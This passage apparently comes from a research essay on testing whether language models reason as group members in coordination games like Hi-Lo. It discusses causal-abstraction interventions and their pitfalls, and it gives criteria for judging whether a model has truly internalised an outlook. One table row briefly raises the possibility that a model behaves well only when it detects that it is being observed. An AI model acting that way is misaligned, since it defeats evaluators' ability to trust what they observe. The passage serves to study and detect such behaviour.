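The same thing could happen in Hi-Lo. A model that can read the payoffs probably has a direction that distinguishes prompts where Circle-Circle is best from prompts where Square-Square is. Another direction probably pushes the answer towards Circle or Square. A search could combine the two directions and make the model seem to use the best pair when its choice depends on the order of the options. The search could produce a false forecast in the same way.

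In a less artificial example, Sutter and colleagues found directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations that seemed to store the carried 1 in two-digit addition, because replacing their values changed the tens digit as expected. But removing these directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model evidently didn't need them for addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses it.

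The experimenter can run the same check here by removing the supposed best-pair directions and seeing whether the choice still follows the payoffs. If it does, the model probably wasn't using them, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. As a control, the prompt could mention something irrelevant, such as whether the game takes place in the morning or the afternoon, and the search could try to link this to Circle and Square. If the search succeeds as well as it does with the best pair, its success with the best pair means little.

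The program also needs limits on how it may transform the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such limits, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm. Its experiments reached 100% accuracy with language models that still had random parameters. Limiting the search to simple rotations of the activations avoids this extreme but doesn't rule out parasite features.

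Directions can also depend on the researchers' choice of prompts, as the "cooperation" direction in Llama-3-8B did. The experimenter should repeat the search on separate sets of games and test every result on games that were not used to find it.

Even after these checks, more than one algorithm may fit, as in Alpaca. Replacing the best pair would affect a player with Duijf's unusual motive and a simple group reasoner in the same way. The model may also use an algorithm that nobody has thought of. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises the standard method for requiring researchers to propose a full algorithm before studying the model. If neither algorithm fits, the experimenter learns only that either both descriptions are wrong or the search failed.

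Models whose algorithm is already known would help to interpret such a failure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to train a network so that its internal structure follows a chosen algorithm. An experimenter could train one small model to follow the individual algorithm and another to follow the group algorithm, then check whether the full procedure identifies each correctly. If it can't, its result on a larger model would be weak evidence.

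### Has the outlook taken hold?

Habdank suggests five criteria for telling whether a model has internalised a worldview or has only learned to talk about it. They apply fairly well to group deliberation.

| Habdank's criterion | Counterpart for group deliberation |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour doesn't depend on signs of being observed | The model looks for the best pair in ordinary work as well as in obvious tests |
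| It extends to unfamiliar situations described without the worldview's vocabulary | It does so in new games that don't mention teams or "we" |
| The model's measured belief predicts its choices, and changing the belief changes them | Its estimate of whether the partner is a teammate affects its choice as group reasoning predicts |
| Belief and behaviour withstand pressure that brings no new evidence | "Smart players look after themselves" doesn't change its choice, but evidence about the partner can |
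| Its internal representations differ from those of a model that only imitates the language | Interchange interventions distinguish copy A from copy D |

Habdank treats mentions of the worldview in a model's reasoning only as a sign that training conveyed it. A count of "we" should be treated the same way. He would call a model that met all the criteria except the last one "behaviorally aligned", but not yet verified.

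These criteria measure how firmly a model holds an outlook, not which form of reasoning it uses. A benefactor who reasons as an individual could care about the group in every setting, resist pressure to be selfish, and have internal representations that match. A model that really does look for the best pair when prompted may stop as soon as the prompt changes. Someone who wants to rely on a group-minded model needs to know both how it reasons and how firmly it holds its outlook.

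### Two copies as one agent

The experiment described so far concerns one model's reasoning. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group of agents as a collective agent if describing it as a single rational agent with a goal correctly predicts what it does, including after someone changes its circumstances. Their formal definition also uses causal abstraction, but it applies the simple description to a group instead of a network.

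In a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, the citizens of each country vote on how much to pollute. Jørgensen and colleagues treated each country as a single agent and tried to predict the outcomes after the citizens' preferences changed. How well this worked depended on the voting rule. When each country adopted its median vote, the prediction error was 88.6% smaller than when assuming that nothing had changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3% larger.

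One example has the payoffs of Hi-Lo. If each player chooses the best reply to the other, the pair can end up at Hi-Hi or Lo-Lo. A single agent choosing for both would always pick Hi-Hi, so describing the pair as a single agent is incorrect. Sharing a goal isn't enough to make the players a collective agent, just as it isn't enough to make a benefactor choose Hi.

The result changes if each player is a "first mover", who assumes the other will then respond in the best way. A first mover expects 2 from Hi and 1 from Lo, so plays Hi. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair now counts as a collective agent. But each player could reason entirely as an individual: "If I play Hi, he will respond with Hi." Their definition isn't meant to exclude this, because it covers only behaviour.

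A developer could run this test on two copies of a model to see whether treating them as a single agent predicts what they do together when the payoffs change. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the test to language models but haven't done so. Two copies might pass because each deliberates in the group mode, because each reasons as a first mover, or because they share a habit that happens to match the payoffs.

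One more change to the prompt could separate the first mover from the group reasoner. The experimenter tells the model that its partner has already made a choice and can't change it, but doesn't reveal what the choice was. A first mover can no longer expect the partner to respond to her choice, so she has to predict what the partner chose. A group reasoner who trusts that her partner is a teammate still plays Hi, because both players play Hi in the best pair.
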